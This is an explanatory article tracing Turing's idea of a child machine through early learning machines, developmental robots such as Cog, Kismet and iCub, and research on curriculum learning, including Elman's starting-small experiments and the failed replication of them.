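# Child machines: attempts to raise artificial minds by stages and experience

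## What did Turing mean by a child machine?

A child machine is a simple learning program that becomes intelligent through education. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper better known for the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the last part of the paper, Turing considers how to build a machine that could do well at this game. He suggests writing a program that resembles a child's mind and teaching it, rather than trying to program an adult mind directly.

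Researchers have since tried many versions of that suggestion, with infant-like robots, lessons sorted from easy to hard, video from cameras on babies' heads and programs that pick their own goals. All of them give the learner an *upbringing*, which means training in stages through its own experience, often with a teacher. Today's large AI systems instead learn mostly by *bulk training*, which means training on a very large fixed dataset, usually in shuffled order. It is an open question whether an upbringing gives abilities or values that hold up better than those from bulk training. The details of Turing's proposal are a good place to start, partly because he tried to teach such a machine himself and was disappointed.

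### A million days of programming

Turing arrived at the child by way of a labour estimate. Guesses at the storage capacity of the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned towards the low end, thought that most of the capacity went on visual memories, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, about half of what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds by his reckoning. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. So the job comes to

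10^9 digits ÷ 10^3 digits a day = 10^6 working days,

a million days, which he put as some sixty people working steadily for fifty years. That is 3,000 working years of about 333 days each, with hardly a day off and, as he admitted, nothing going into the waste-paper basket. He wanted a quicker way.

Turing guessed the figure of 10^9, and he assumed that a programmer would have to write every digit by hand. But his conclusion holds even if the guess was far off. If the true number were ten times smaller, the job would still take six people fifty years, and they would have to know what to write. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing conceded that very little was known about how to program a machine to think, and said only that the process should be close to teaching.

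In the 1950 paper, Turing attributed the state of an adult mind to three things: its initial state, say at birth; the education it has received; and other experience that nobody would call education. But his plan has only two parts, a child program and a process for educating it. He leaves out the other experience without comment, which is a little odd, since a child spends much of its day outside lessons. In an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he had grouped education and experience together as "interference", meaning any outside influence that changes how a machine behaves, including conversation and everything a person sees.

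Turing compared the newborn brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Mechanism here means whatever is already written in the book. If a newborn brain contains little of it, a programmer could write something similar fairly easily, and teaching would fill the rest. Turing assumed that this teaching would take about as much work as it takes with a human child. Twenty years of schooling, with a teacher present every day, is about 7,300 days, compared with about a million days of work to program an adult mind directly.

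Turing did not expect to find a good child program at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it, and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change likely to fix it instead of relying on random mutations.

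Turing left open how much to build into the child machine before its education began. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference from the start. In his example of the second kind, the machine stores "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" as a fact, along with the proposition that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the order "Do your homework now", and it is built to act on any order it has classed as well established. Researchers still disagree about how much to build in. The most famous example is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computation outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

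### Unorganised machines, pain and pleasure

In his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, Turing proposed more concretely what the blank notebook might be. He conjectured that an infant's cortex is an *unorganised machine*, a mass of simple parts with largely random connections, which training puts in order. His evidence was more suggestive than strong. He argued that people on the two sides of the English Channel speak different languages because of their training, not because their brains grew differently, and that a random arrangement would need fewer genes than, say, the circuit that controls breathing.

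The simplest of Turing's designs, the A-type, consists of many units, each taking two inputs from randomly chosen units. At every tick of a shared clock, a unit outputs 0 if both its inputs were 1 at the previous tick, and 1 otherwise. The B-type adds a switch to each connection, which makes the connection either reverse its signal or always send 1, effectively disconnecting it. Training a B-type therefore means setting switches. Turing believed that a large enough B-type could do any job with the right settings. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, point out that this is false of the machine as he defined it, but becomes true if each connection has two switches in a row. A bigger problem was that Turing had no procedure for finding the right settings.

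For his teaching experiments he used a third design, the P-type, which is not a network at all. It is a program with holes in it. At each moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of situations, and a table lists, for each, an action and an entry that decides what comes next. An entry may be 0 or 1, and either *tentative* or *definite*, or it may be missing, in which case it counts as *uncertain*. Copeland and Proudfoot give a small example with five situations:

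| Situation | Action | Entry | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | uncertain | open |
| 2 | B | definite 0 | 4 |
| 3 | B | tentative 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | uncertain | open |
| 5 | B | definite 1 | 1 |

The number of the machine's next situation is the remainder after doubling the present number, adding 1 if the entry is 1, and dividing by five. If the machine starts in situation 2, it performs B and goes to 4. There it performs A, finds no entry, and picks a digit at random. If it picks 0, it writes "tentative 0" in the gap and goes to situation 3 (eight divided by five leaves three), where it performs B and returns to 2. It then repeats B, A, B until somebody interferes.

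The teacher can interfere with a pleasure signal or a pain signal. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry definite, so the loop becomes permanent. A pain signal resets every tentative entry to uncertain, so the machine has to guess again in situations 3 and 4, and the loop breaks if either guess comes out differently. Because a pain signal doesn't identify the guess that was at fault, it erases good guesses along with bad ones. No later signal can change a definite entry, so a careless reward makes any bad guesses permanent.

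The training was meant first to instill what Turing called discipline. Its extreme form is a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure it receives as instructions. But a person with discipline alone would have no common sense, would follow the most ridiculous orders without objection, and would sink into a stupor when the orders ran out. Intelligence also needs what Turing called initiative, which he defined as whatever must be added to discipline to get intelligence. His example of a university graduate is more helpful. Teachers spent years laying down standard routines in the graduate's brain, and the graduate can now combine them in new ways, vary them slightly and put them to new uses.

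### Why the lessons disappointed him

Turing did get a P-type as far as discipline, by giving it an external memory and turning it into a universal machine. He worked by hand on paper because he had no electronic computer. First he let the machine run for a long time under continuous pain, so that no guess became permanent, and varied its inputs. From some thousands of moments of its behaviour he worked out which situation it was in at any time, and so reconstructed its table. Then he worked out which entries would make it a universal machine. Only then did he let it wander from situation to situation while he applied pain for wrong or irrelevant choices and pleasure for right ones.

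The teacher worked out how the pupil operated, then used reward and punishment to put in an answer he already had. Turing found the method "perhaps a little disappointing", since nobody teaches a child like that. It also went against his own view, quoted by Proudfoot in *Child machines*, that the teacher should be someone with an interest in the project who has no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. In 1950 Turing wrote that he had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. In a BBC discussion two years later, he said that teaching a machine even a simple operation had taken a great deal of intervention.

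Turing hoped to see whether a machine would reuse old lessons in new ones. For example, he wanted to teach it to add, later teach it to multiply by repeated addition, and see whether multiplying took it through the same situations as adding. He could picture how this might happen but could not run an experiment large enough to show it. He also wanted to program a fixed teaching policy into a computer, leave it running, and look in from time to time like an "inspector of schools", but Copeland and Proudfoot report that by the time he had access to a real computer, at Manchester, his interests had moved to biological growth.

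Turing's experiment is weak evidence against child machines because it tested only one design with one teacher, and he worked it out with pencil and paper. Copeland and Proudfoot trace the trouble with his unorganised machines to the lack of small adjustments. Later training methods succeeded because they change the strength of each connection slightly at each step, so the machine can gradually approach the right behaviour. A switch in a B-type is either on or off, and the P-type has the same problem because its entries jump from open to fixed.

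Turing's other reservation was that reward and punishment carry very little information. A pupil taught only through them receives at most one bit per reward or punishment. Turing's example was "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who had to discover the text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Picking one letter out of twenty-six takes between four and five yes-or-no answers, so blindly guessing a poem of a thousand letters would take about 4,700.

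Turing's remedy was to add a second, "unemotional" channel. The teacher uses reward and punishment to train the machine to obey orders in some simple language, and then gives the orders directly. Punishment also becomes rarer as the pupil learns what precedes it. Proudfoot cites Turing's remark that certain angry looks from the schoolmaster might come to replace the cane.

### Chess or English

In 1948 Turing considered replacing a man part by part with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, and letting the result roam the countryside to learn for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical, and dangerous to ordinary citizens. He preferred a brain more or less without a body, and listed five subjects it could start with: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography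 and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.

By 1950 Turing had become more even-handed. He suggested that one could start with something abstract, such as chess, or buy the best sense organs available and teach the machine to understand and speak English by pointing at things and naming them, as parents do. He did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both. He regarded legs and eyes as optional either way. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had received an excellent education, which he took to show that a pupil needs only some means of two-way communication. Roboticists began seriously pursuing the sensory approach in the 1990s.

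### How networks learn now

The artificial neural network is a successor to the unorganised machine, and it allows the small adjustments that Turing's designs lacked. It consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next, and the network's abilities depend on these weights. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights. Engineers first set them to random values, so the model starts out more or less as blank sheets.

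Training then adjusts them to reduce error. For each batch of examples, a procedure measures the network's error L, calculates for every weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and nudges the weight the helpful way:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. If that probability was 0.01, the error is about 4.6; if it was 0.5, the error is about 0.7. When this adjustment is repeated over a vast collection of text, the model learns grammar, facts and much else, because these help it predict.

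This first and longest phase of training is called *pretraining*. Developers usually shuffle the data so that each batch is a fair sample of the whole. *Fine-tuning* is further, shorter training that adapts the pretrained model to a task or a way of behaving, such as answering questions politely.

*Reinforcement learning* is the modern form of pain and pleasure. The program receives a number as its reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable, which is very close to the definition of reward in the 1950 paper. Developers often use it late in a model's training, with rewards that reflect what people prefer. The "Casabianca" problem remains, since a whole answer may earn a single number. Prediction gives much more feedback. When a model chooses among 50,000 possible pieces of text, the correct choice can supply up to about 16 bits of information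 at every step. Language models acquire most of their knowledge through prediction, which resembles Turing's unemotional channel.

Turing was clearly right on one point, since nobody builds a capable AI system by writing out its adult knowledge by hand at a thousand digits a day. But training a system involves much less than bringing it up. A pretrained model starts from something like Turing's initial state and is then trained on a great deal of text. It usually has no planned sequence of lessons and no say in what it reads, and the text does not react to its mistakes.

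### Four ingredients of an upbringing, and two kinds of sturdiness

The proposal to raise a machine like a child is hard to test because a human child gets everything at once. It is easier to test when divided into four ingredients that experimenters can vary separately.

One part of a child machine's education is the order of lessons. Turing's plan to teach addition before multiplication depends on it, as does his hope, quoted by Proudfoot, of a snowball effect in which each thing learned makes the next easier. Another part is the source of experience, which could be a library, a chessboard, a camera or a body that can roam the countryside. A third is a teacher who responds to the pupil. Turing concluded from Helen Keller's case that communication has to run in both directions, so that what the teacher does next depends on what the pupil has just done. The last is the learner's own choices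 about what to try, which relate to what Turing called initiative.

A method can use some of these four ingredients without the others. A developer can sort a fixed set of texts from easy to hard and change nothing except the order, and a robot can gather all its own experience without a teacher. When a childlike method beats bulk training, researchers have to ask which ingredient caused the improvement, and whether the learner simply received more or better data.

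"Better" also needs a definition. The usual claim is that an upbringing produces *sturdier* results, and "sturdier" has to be defined separately for abilities and for values.

An ability is sturdy if it holds up on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network learns to add three-digit numbers. Testing it on new three-digit sums is a mild check, and testing it on six-digit sums is a harder one. If its accuracy collapses, it learned something narrower than addition. The natural measure of sturdiness is the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar cases, compared across learners that do equally well on the familiar ones.

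A machine's values are its settled tendencies to favour some kinds of conduct or outcome over others. This definition assumes nothing about feelings, a reservation Turing also made about his pain and pleasure signals. A value is sturdy if it holds up under further training and under pressure. For example, a model trained to be honest would have to stay honest after someone fine-tuned it to sell insurance, when a user insisted on a lie, and when a lie would earn a higher reward.

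An ability can be sturdy while a value in the same system is fragile, or the reverse, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. Sturdiness is also not always desirable in a value. Turing remarked that learned processes never give completely certain results, because if they did, they could not be unlearned. The P-type's definite entries cannot be unlearned, so a teacher who has rewarded the wrong habit cannot remove it.

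## What happened to the robots and programs raised like infants?

Programmers began building child machines soon after Turing's paper appeared. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger, at Cambridge, wrote a "shopping programme" that he described as a child machine. It searched for items in the shops of a small simulated world and remembered what each shop stocked, so it could later go straight to the right one. Proudfoot lists it among several early efforts that Turing influenced. In most of the more ambitious attempts of the following decades, the machine learned something, but far less than a child does, and it rarely built on what it had learned.

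### Matchboxes and blocks

Donald Michie discussed the child machine with Turing when both worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and the idea settled his choice of career. His machine MENACE, from the early 1960s, played noughts and crosses and was made of about three hundred matchboxes, one for each position it might face. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a move. To choose its move, Michie drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a win he added beads of the drawn colour to each box used, and after a loss he took the drawn beads away.

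MENACE's training used Turing's pleasure and pain, with the small adjustments that the P-type lacked. Adding or removing a bead only shifted the odds of a move, so MENACE could improve gradually. But Michie had worked out the positions and moves himself, and the machine learned only the odds, so it could never have learned another game.

At Edinburgh, Michie's group then built the Freddy robots, which learned to handle objects and to assemble a toy from differently shaped blocks. In 2001 Michie thought AI was part of the way to a child machine, since programmers knew how to acquire knowledge and represent it in a program. He thought the missing part was rapport, because teaching will probably fail unless the pupil behaves enough like a person for teacher and pupil to communicate dependably.

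### Cog and Kismet

The most ambitious of these projects began in 1993 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, proposed to spend five years building a humanoid robot with sight, hearing, hands and "the beginnings of language". It would learn partly from people, who would guide its arms and voice their approval. The robot, Cog, was a torso with a head and two arms on a fixed base, and racks of computers beside it served as its brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who joined the team, expected it to be able to speak. According to a news report, India Environment Portal's *Little brother's tale*, the eventual hope was to give Cog the intelligence of a two-year-old.

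Cog's best example of staged learning was reaching for things it saw. Adams, Breazeal and colleagues describe the process in *Humanoid Robots*. Cog first learned to turn its eyes towards an interesting object, and then its head. Next it reached out with an arm, looked at where the hand had ended up, and used the eye-movement map it already had to work out how far the arm had missed. It used that error to train the arm. After a few hours without a teacher, Cog could reach a target effectively. Learning in this order was easier than learning everything at once, which would have meant converting a position in a two-dimensional image into settings for nine joints. The engineers had built in a handful of arm postures, and the robot only learned how to blend them.

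Other skills needed hardly any learning. The arms could turn a crank, saw wood and play with a slinky because a simple oscillating circuit at each joint adjusted its rhythm to the physics of the task. The group's *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) lists more than a dozen such abilities and describes them as components that the group was only beginning to combine into higher-level behaviours.

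Matthew Marjanović worked on Cog from the start and hoped to teach it to make pancakes. Ten years later, in *Teaching an Old Robot New Tricks* (2003), he wrote that the project had achieved none of its grandest goals, including his. He added that neither Cog nor Kismet had learned any lasting behaviour until a colleague's work at about the same time as his own. Until then, the robots had adjusted the settings of functions that programmers had built in, and a system that imitated gestures discarded each one when it saw the next.

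So Marjanović wrote a system that would keep what it learned. Cog moved at random, and when it did something the trainer liked, the trainer squeezed its hand. The software counted the squeeze as a reward and compared the positions of the joints around that time with their positions at other times. If the positions of some joints clearly differed, it stored their typical position around the reward as a new action. It used similar comparisons to find what Cog had been seeing or feeling when an action earned a reward, and from then on it performed the action whenever that stimulus returned. Cog learned in this way to point its finger when touched and to move its arm to set postures when it saw a red ball or a green tube.

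This is recognisably Turing's method, and it had some of the same problems. When two postures were rewarded in one session, Cog could learn the average of the two. The software registered strain in the joints and muscles as a kind of pain, but no part of it used the signal to learn. Cog also could not forget a trigger, so once it had learned to raise its arm at the green tube, it would always try to. Marjanović listed these gaps himself. Cog learned only a few gestures this way, but nobody got further with teaching it in person.

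Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet in the same laboratory. It was a robot head with large eyes, ears, eyebrows and lips, which moved according to a programmed model of emotion. The model was meant to let the robot influence its teacher. If an instructor went too fast, for example, a robot could look confused, and the instructor would naturally slow down. Proudfoot reports that people used baby talk with Kismet, mirrored its expressions and apologised for disturbing it.

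But Kismet didn't learn from any of this attention. Marjanović described its behaviour as "a transient dance of hard-coded primitives". It could hold somebody's gaze and express delight, but it kept no knowledge of the person. If Michie was right about rapport, Kismet had at least the appearance of it but lacked the ability to learn. Proudfoot doubts even the appearance. She argues that a smile has to occur among other fluid, appropriate behaviour, and that Kismet only made the shape of one.

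### A toddler made of text

The Israeli company Ai, by contrast, gave its program no body. Around 2001 it was raising the program, called HAL, through typed conversation. In *Creating AI*, Treister-Goren and Hutchens describe a cycle in which the company's researchers wrote a learning algorithm, trained it to converse, and used the results to write a better one. This resembles Turing's plan to find a good child program by trial and error. Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist, did the training. The Tribune (2001) reported that she talked to HAL and read it stories much as a mother would, and that the company aimed to have an "adult" program that could pass the Turing test (Turing's imitation game) within ten years.

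BBC News reported that a language expert had read transcripts of the conversations and found all the normal traits of an 18-month-old. The blog post *megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv* (2010) reprints one conversation of the kind the expert may have read. Told that daddy is at work, HAL answers "daddy work bye bye". When the trainer suggests packing for the park, it offers "ball now park". When she says that they need something to eat, it gives a muddled reply about a banana, a story and night, and when prompted again, it says "banana".

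HAL's fragments do read like a toddler's, but they are weak evidence. The trainer supplies the topic and the grammar, and she treats each fragment as if it made sense, as parents do, which makes the fragments look meaningful. A much simpler program that picked out associated words could do well under those conditions. The expert apparently judged transcripts without talking to HAL, and toddler talk is easy to imitate because readers forgive almost any mistake.

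*Re: Turing Test question*, an email posted by the University of Southampton, objected at the time that there is no such thing as a toddler's Turing test. The test requires a system to do everything a real person can do, indistinguishably from a person. This may be too strict for judging progress, since a program might reasonably start by matching an infant. But the objection is a fair criticism of the company's forecast, because nothing in the transcripts indicated that the method would take HAL from the level of an 18-month-old to that of a three-year-old, let alone an adult. The company did not produce an adult HAL within the ten years it had forecast.

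### Developmental robotics

In 2001 the computer scientist Juyang Weng, of Michigan State University, and several colleagues proposed an approach called "autonomous mental development" in the journal *Science*. Weng wanted engineers to write a *developmental program* without knowing which tasks the robot would later face, whereas they ordinarily write a program for a known task. The robot would switch on, as if at birth, and learn through its own sensors and movements while people taught it, and nobody would reprogram it for each new job. Trainers steered Weng's robot SAIL along corridors by pressing its touch sensors until it could steer itself. This showed that one general learning program could pick up a skill from physical guidance, though much ordinary robot software can also follow a corridor.

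Babybot illustrates why Weng's rule is harder to satisfy than it looks. The robot, which Giorgio Metta built in Genoa, began with random eye and arm movements and progressed to moving its eyes accurately, moving its head, tracking its arm, and finally touching moving objects, closely matching an infant's progress. But Marjanović pointed out that Metta had fixed the sequence in advance and wired in every function, so learning only filled in the missing numbers.

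Metta later helped design the iCub, a child-sized robot that a European project made available to many laboratories. Vernon, Metta and Sandini report that it has 53 independently controlled movements, 18 of them in the hands, and legs for crawling and sitting up. Each laboratory taught its own iCub its own skill, and the skills did not accumulate in one robot.

Scientific American's *AI Takes Baby Steps* described DeeChee, an iCub robot at the University of Hertfordshire, as learning words from people as a small child does. DeeChee started by babbling syllables at random. Volunteers spoke to it as they would to a toddler, and the syllables they used most became more frequent in its babble. After a few minutes it produced some real words, though it had learned only how they sound and nothing about what they mean.

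Javier Movellan's team at the University of California, San Diego, built Diego-san, a realistic robot toddler whose learned and programmed behaviours are easy to confuse. It learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth, which Movellan regarded as the very beginning of gesturing. Its smiles were programmed to follow a pattern the researchers had found in babies, who time their smiles to keep their mothers smiling as long as possible while smiling as little as possible themselves. People reacted to the robot as mothers do to babies. Proudfoot concluded that developmental robotics, as the field is known, still had a long way to go to reach even the social intelligence of an infant.

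Some of the work has since moved into simulation. MIMo, a virtual infant from Jochen Triesch's group in Frankfurt, has two eyes, a sense of balance and touch sensors over its whole skin. The first version had the body of an 18-month-old and learned skills such as reaching for objects and standing up through reinforcement learning. A 2025 version grows from birth to 24 months, and its eyesight sharpens as it ages. The designers specified how it grows and which tasks it learns, and it still learns one skill at a time.

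### Why did they fall short?

The best-supported explanation is that researchers built skills separately and could not combine them. In 1998, Brooks and colleagues listed this as an open problem, asking how subsystems with conflicting goals could act coherently. Earlier work had enabled Cog to learn how its head and eyes move together, but Marjanović's vision system calculated this from measurements of the head instead. He estimated in his thesis that fitting any one of the previous projects into his framework would probably take another dissertation. Cog was developed for ten years, but no part of its education lasted that long.

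Combined parts also interacted in ways that nobody had planned. Cog seemed to look around the room naturally until, one night, a filter that responded to strong colours stopped working and the robot stared at the ceiling. The filter for skin tones had been drawing its gaze up all along, while the colour filter had been drawing it down to the blue floor. Marjanović concluded that Cog would always stare at the ceiling in a room without such a floor. Cog did poorly on the test of sturdiness, although its makers had expected life in a real room to make it robust.

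The robots may also have had too little experience. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day gets about 3,650 hours of it in the first year. Cog learned to reach in a few hours, and experiments in developmental robotics have seldom lasted longer than a few days. Physical robots can't gain experience faster than real time, and someone has to maintain them. Marjanović's software lost some of the little teaching it had, because it recorded in five-minute blocks and a trainer who started late in a block might waste two minutes. But nobody has raised one robot continuously for a year, so it is conjecture that more hours would have been enough. Simulation is weak evidence against this idea. MIMo can practise faster than real time and still learns separate skills, but its designers never tried to give it a general education.

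The learning systems were also small. In 1993, Brooks and Stein thought there was plausibly enough computing power for the job for the first time. By 2003 Cog had 28 ordinary processors, the fastest running at 800 megahertz, and about half of them handled sensors and motors. Marjanović's system summarised each trigger as a single cluster of similar sensations, so it couldn't learn to respond to a touch and a sight together. Such a system would not have reached the level of a two-year-old however long someone taught it. Nobody tried training a large network on Cog's experience, so it is unknown whether that would have worked. With only a few hours of experience, a large network might have memorised it.

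The field also lacked common tests. In 1998 Brooks and colleagues asked how best to evaluate a robot that develops and interacts socially, but they had no answer. Some years later a British proposal, *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, was still suggesting targets for robots with some of the abilities of a child aged two to five. Without common tests, a team could hardly tell whether its robot was ahead of others, and claims such as HAL's 18-month level were hard to check. Tests might have led to better robots, but more likely they would have shown sooner that progress was slow.

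### The robots that had no childhood

Robots have improved a great deal since then, mostly through a different approach. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plates in the sink", and outputs movements for a robot. Its developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it on recordings of robots at work. In many of these recordings, people are operating the robots' arms by remote control.

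In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they still made mistakes. The same year Google DeepMind demonstrated robots that used its Gemini Robotics model to fold paper and pack a lunch box. After ten years, Cog could lift its arm at a red ball. The gap in handling unfamiliar settings is just as wide, since a strange kitchen is a much harder test than a floor of a different colour.

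Bulk training does not explain all of this. The newer robots also had better hardware and far more computing power, and the programs raised like infants never had a large network to train. But the comparison does undermine the stronger claim behind Cog, that a machine must build its understanding from its own bodily experience, because the new robots get much of what they know about plates and sinks from other people's pictures and sentences.

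They haven't abandoned upbringing altogether, either. A person who steers a robot arm through a task is teaching it, even if the demonstration goes into a large dataset and the person never sees the robot's mistakes. Later in 2025 Physical Intelligence added a phase in which the robot practised a task itself and people corrected it when it went wrong. Practice and correction proved useful, but they came after the bulk training.

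### Were they meant to become intelligent?

Many developmental roboticists would object to the comparison because they built robots to test theories of how infants develop. Brooks and Stein had already named understanding human cognition as one of their two goals in 1993, and they expected the main benefits to come from trying to build the robot rather than from the finished product. The British proposal likewise described its aim as primarily scientific.

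By this standard the results are better, though modest. The most convincing case is Cog's reaching. Biologists had proposed, from work on frogs and rats, that the spinal cord produces movements by blending a few basic postures. When Adams and colleagues put the theory into a robot arm, they found that it couldn't represent positions outside the region enclosed by the starting postures. Building the robot exposed a gap that can go unnoticed on paper. The group also found a simple addition to a leading model of human visual attention that made its response to an object fade after a while. Diego-san's smile was a useful experiment too, because the team could test a baby's timing on adults without needing a baby's cooperation.

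A working robot shows only that a mechanism could produce a behaviour. Cog learned to reach in two steps, but that doesn't establish that infants learn it that way, and a different program might have done equally well. To favour one theory over another, researchers must find a case where the two predict different behaviour and then observe real infants. Adams and colleagues argued that robots would allow experiments too dangerous or unethical to perform on children. A simulated infant that grows, like MIMo, suits such experiments well because a researcher can rerun its infancy with its eyesight blurred for longer than normal and see which later skills suffer.

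## Does it help to teach the easy things first?

Cog's makers had it learn to aim its eyes before its arm, and they argued that this order made reaching easier to learn. To test this, they would have needed a second Cog that learned the same lessons in a different order. The comparison is much easier with a neural network on a computer, because a researcher can train the same network thousands of times and change only the order of the examples. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) dates the first experiment on the question to 1927, when dogs were taught to tell things apart by sight. It describes the gains from ordered lessons as usually modest. There are exceptions, and in one of them the advantage can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

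### A score and a pace

A *curriculum* is a rule that sets when a learner sees each training example or task. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) builds one from a scoring function and a pacing function. The scoring function s(x) gives each example x a number, higher for harder examples. The pacing function g(t) sets how many examples are in use at step t, and the network trains on shuffled batches drawn from the g(t) examples with the lowest scores. For instance, training on 50,000 pictures might begin with the easiest 10,000 and add harder ones until the whole set is in use four-fifths of the way through.

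Reversing the order of the scores gives a hard-first curriculum. Researchers also need a random-order version as a control. It differs from ordinary training because the network still starts with a small set that grows. If it does as well as easy-first training, the improvement came from the growing set rather than the difficulty of the examples.

It is difficult to score how hard an example is, since what is hard for a person may be easy for a network. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) scores logic puzzles by the structure of the problem and ignores superficial features such as the length of the text. For pictures, researchers usually base the score on how other networks perform. They may use the error a trained network makes on the picture, or the point in training after which a network always classifies it correctly. They may also train many networks on random samples that leave the picture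 out and count how often these networks classify it correctly. Wu and colleagues found that such measures largely agree.

Pace matters too. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) compares setting the pace to teaching a class, where going too fast confuses the students and going too slowly wastes their time.

### Starting from a blurred problem

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a more general definition. Let P(z) be the probability of drawing example z from the full training data. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, each example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and the network trains on the distribution

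Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) × P(z)

At the last stage every weight is 1, so the network trains on the full data. The sequence counts as a curriculum if the entropy of Q_λ, a measure of how varied the examples are, rises from stage to stage and no example's weight ever falls. Sorting with a pacing function is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

This definition does not mention difficulty, and Bengio and colleagues left open what "easy" means. They hypothesized that easy examples might help in the same way as the *continuation method* in mathematics, by smoothing the problem at first. Training a network is like walking downhill in fog across a landscape in which height stands for error, and the walker can end up in a shallow valley with a much deeper one nearby. The continuation method first finds the lowest point of a heavily smoothed version of the landscape, where only the broad shape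 remains, then restores the detail little by little while keeping to the bottom of the valley. It often finds a good valley but cannot guarantee the deepest one.

Their clearest experiment trained networks to tell apart small images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Some networks trained on the full set throughout, while others started on the easy set and switched after a fixed number of passes. The best results came from spending the first 128 of at most 256 passes on the easy set. Since these networks had seen more examples altogether, the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together. It still did significantly worse than the best curriculum, so extra data does not explain the gain. They did not try a hard-first order.

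They also trained a small language model on 631 million five-word stretches of Wikipedia. It started with stretches containing only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary grew by 5,000 words on each pass until it reached 20,000. They measured the average logarithm of the rank the model gave the right word, which was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the right word moved from about 17th place to about 16th out of 20,000 candidates. The difference is statistically significant but small.

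### Elman's network and the failed repeat

The idea of training a network on easy material first is older than the term "curriculum learning". Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, used it to try to explain how children learn language. He wrote a small artificial language with English words. Nouns agreed with verbs, some verbs needed an object and others could not take one, and sentences could contain nested clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". A network read one word at a time and tried to predict the next. Along with each word, it received a copy of its own internal state from the previous word, which served as its memory.

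Elman's network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It sometimes matched a distant verb to the right noun but got a nearer one wrong, producing phrases like "the girl chase". Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points each phase until the last had only complex sentences. With this training, the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

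Elman saw that this was a poor model of childhood, because children hear adult grammar from the beginning. He went back to the full language and restricted the network's memory instead. At first he wiped it after every third or fourth word, then after every fourth or fifth, and so on until he no longer wiped it. The first phase took twelve passes through the sentences instead of five, but the final result was as good. He suggested that a child's short memory may help it learn to speak by filtering out long sentences. The child would learn nouns, verbs and plurals from what is left, and this early knowledge would rule out many wrong solutions later.

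In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) could not reproduce the effect. They used nearly the same grammar and the same kind of network as Elman, but most of their languages also had rules of meaning. For example, anybody could walk, but only people could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. They made six versions of the language. One had no rules of meaning and was much like Elman's, and in the other five the proportion of inner clauses that obeyed the rules rose from none to all. For each version, they trained twenty networks on the full mixture from the start and twenty in stages, with 26 passes through the data for both groups. They then compared the best sixteen networks in each group.

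Starting with the full language gave lower error overall, and starting small was not better in any of the six versions. The disadvantage of starting small grew as the rules of meaning covered more of the inner clauses. The researchers then looked for a language in which starting small would help. They found one only when every sentence contained an inner clause that had no connection with the rest of the sentence, not even agreement in number, which is not true of any human language. In this language, the networks that started small had an error of 0.064, against 0.105 for those that started with the full language.

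Rohde and Plaut also copied Elman's training settings, including his very small starting weights. The networks trained on the full language still did better, but every network learned badly, with an error about twenty times higher than under the settings Rohde and Plaut had chosen themselves. This suggests that Elman's first network failed because of its settings, but it does not explain why the network succeeded with staged lessons. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut again concluded that limited memory was unnecessary and that it hindered learning as the languages became more like English.

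Their explanation is that such networks start small without help. A network first learns the links between neighbouring words, which are the easiest to find, and uses them to learn longer ones. In a language with meaning, the words of the inner clause are related to the noun outside it, so the network always has some nearby information to build on. Simplified lessons can lead it to an internal code that suits simple sentences, which it then has to reorganise for complex ones.

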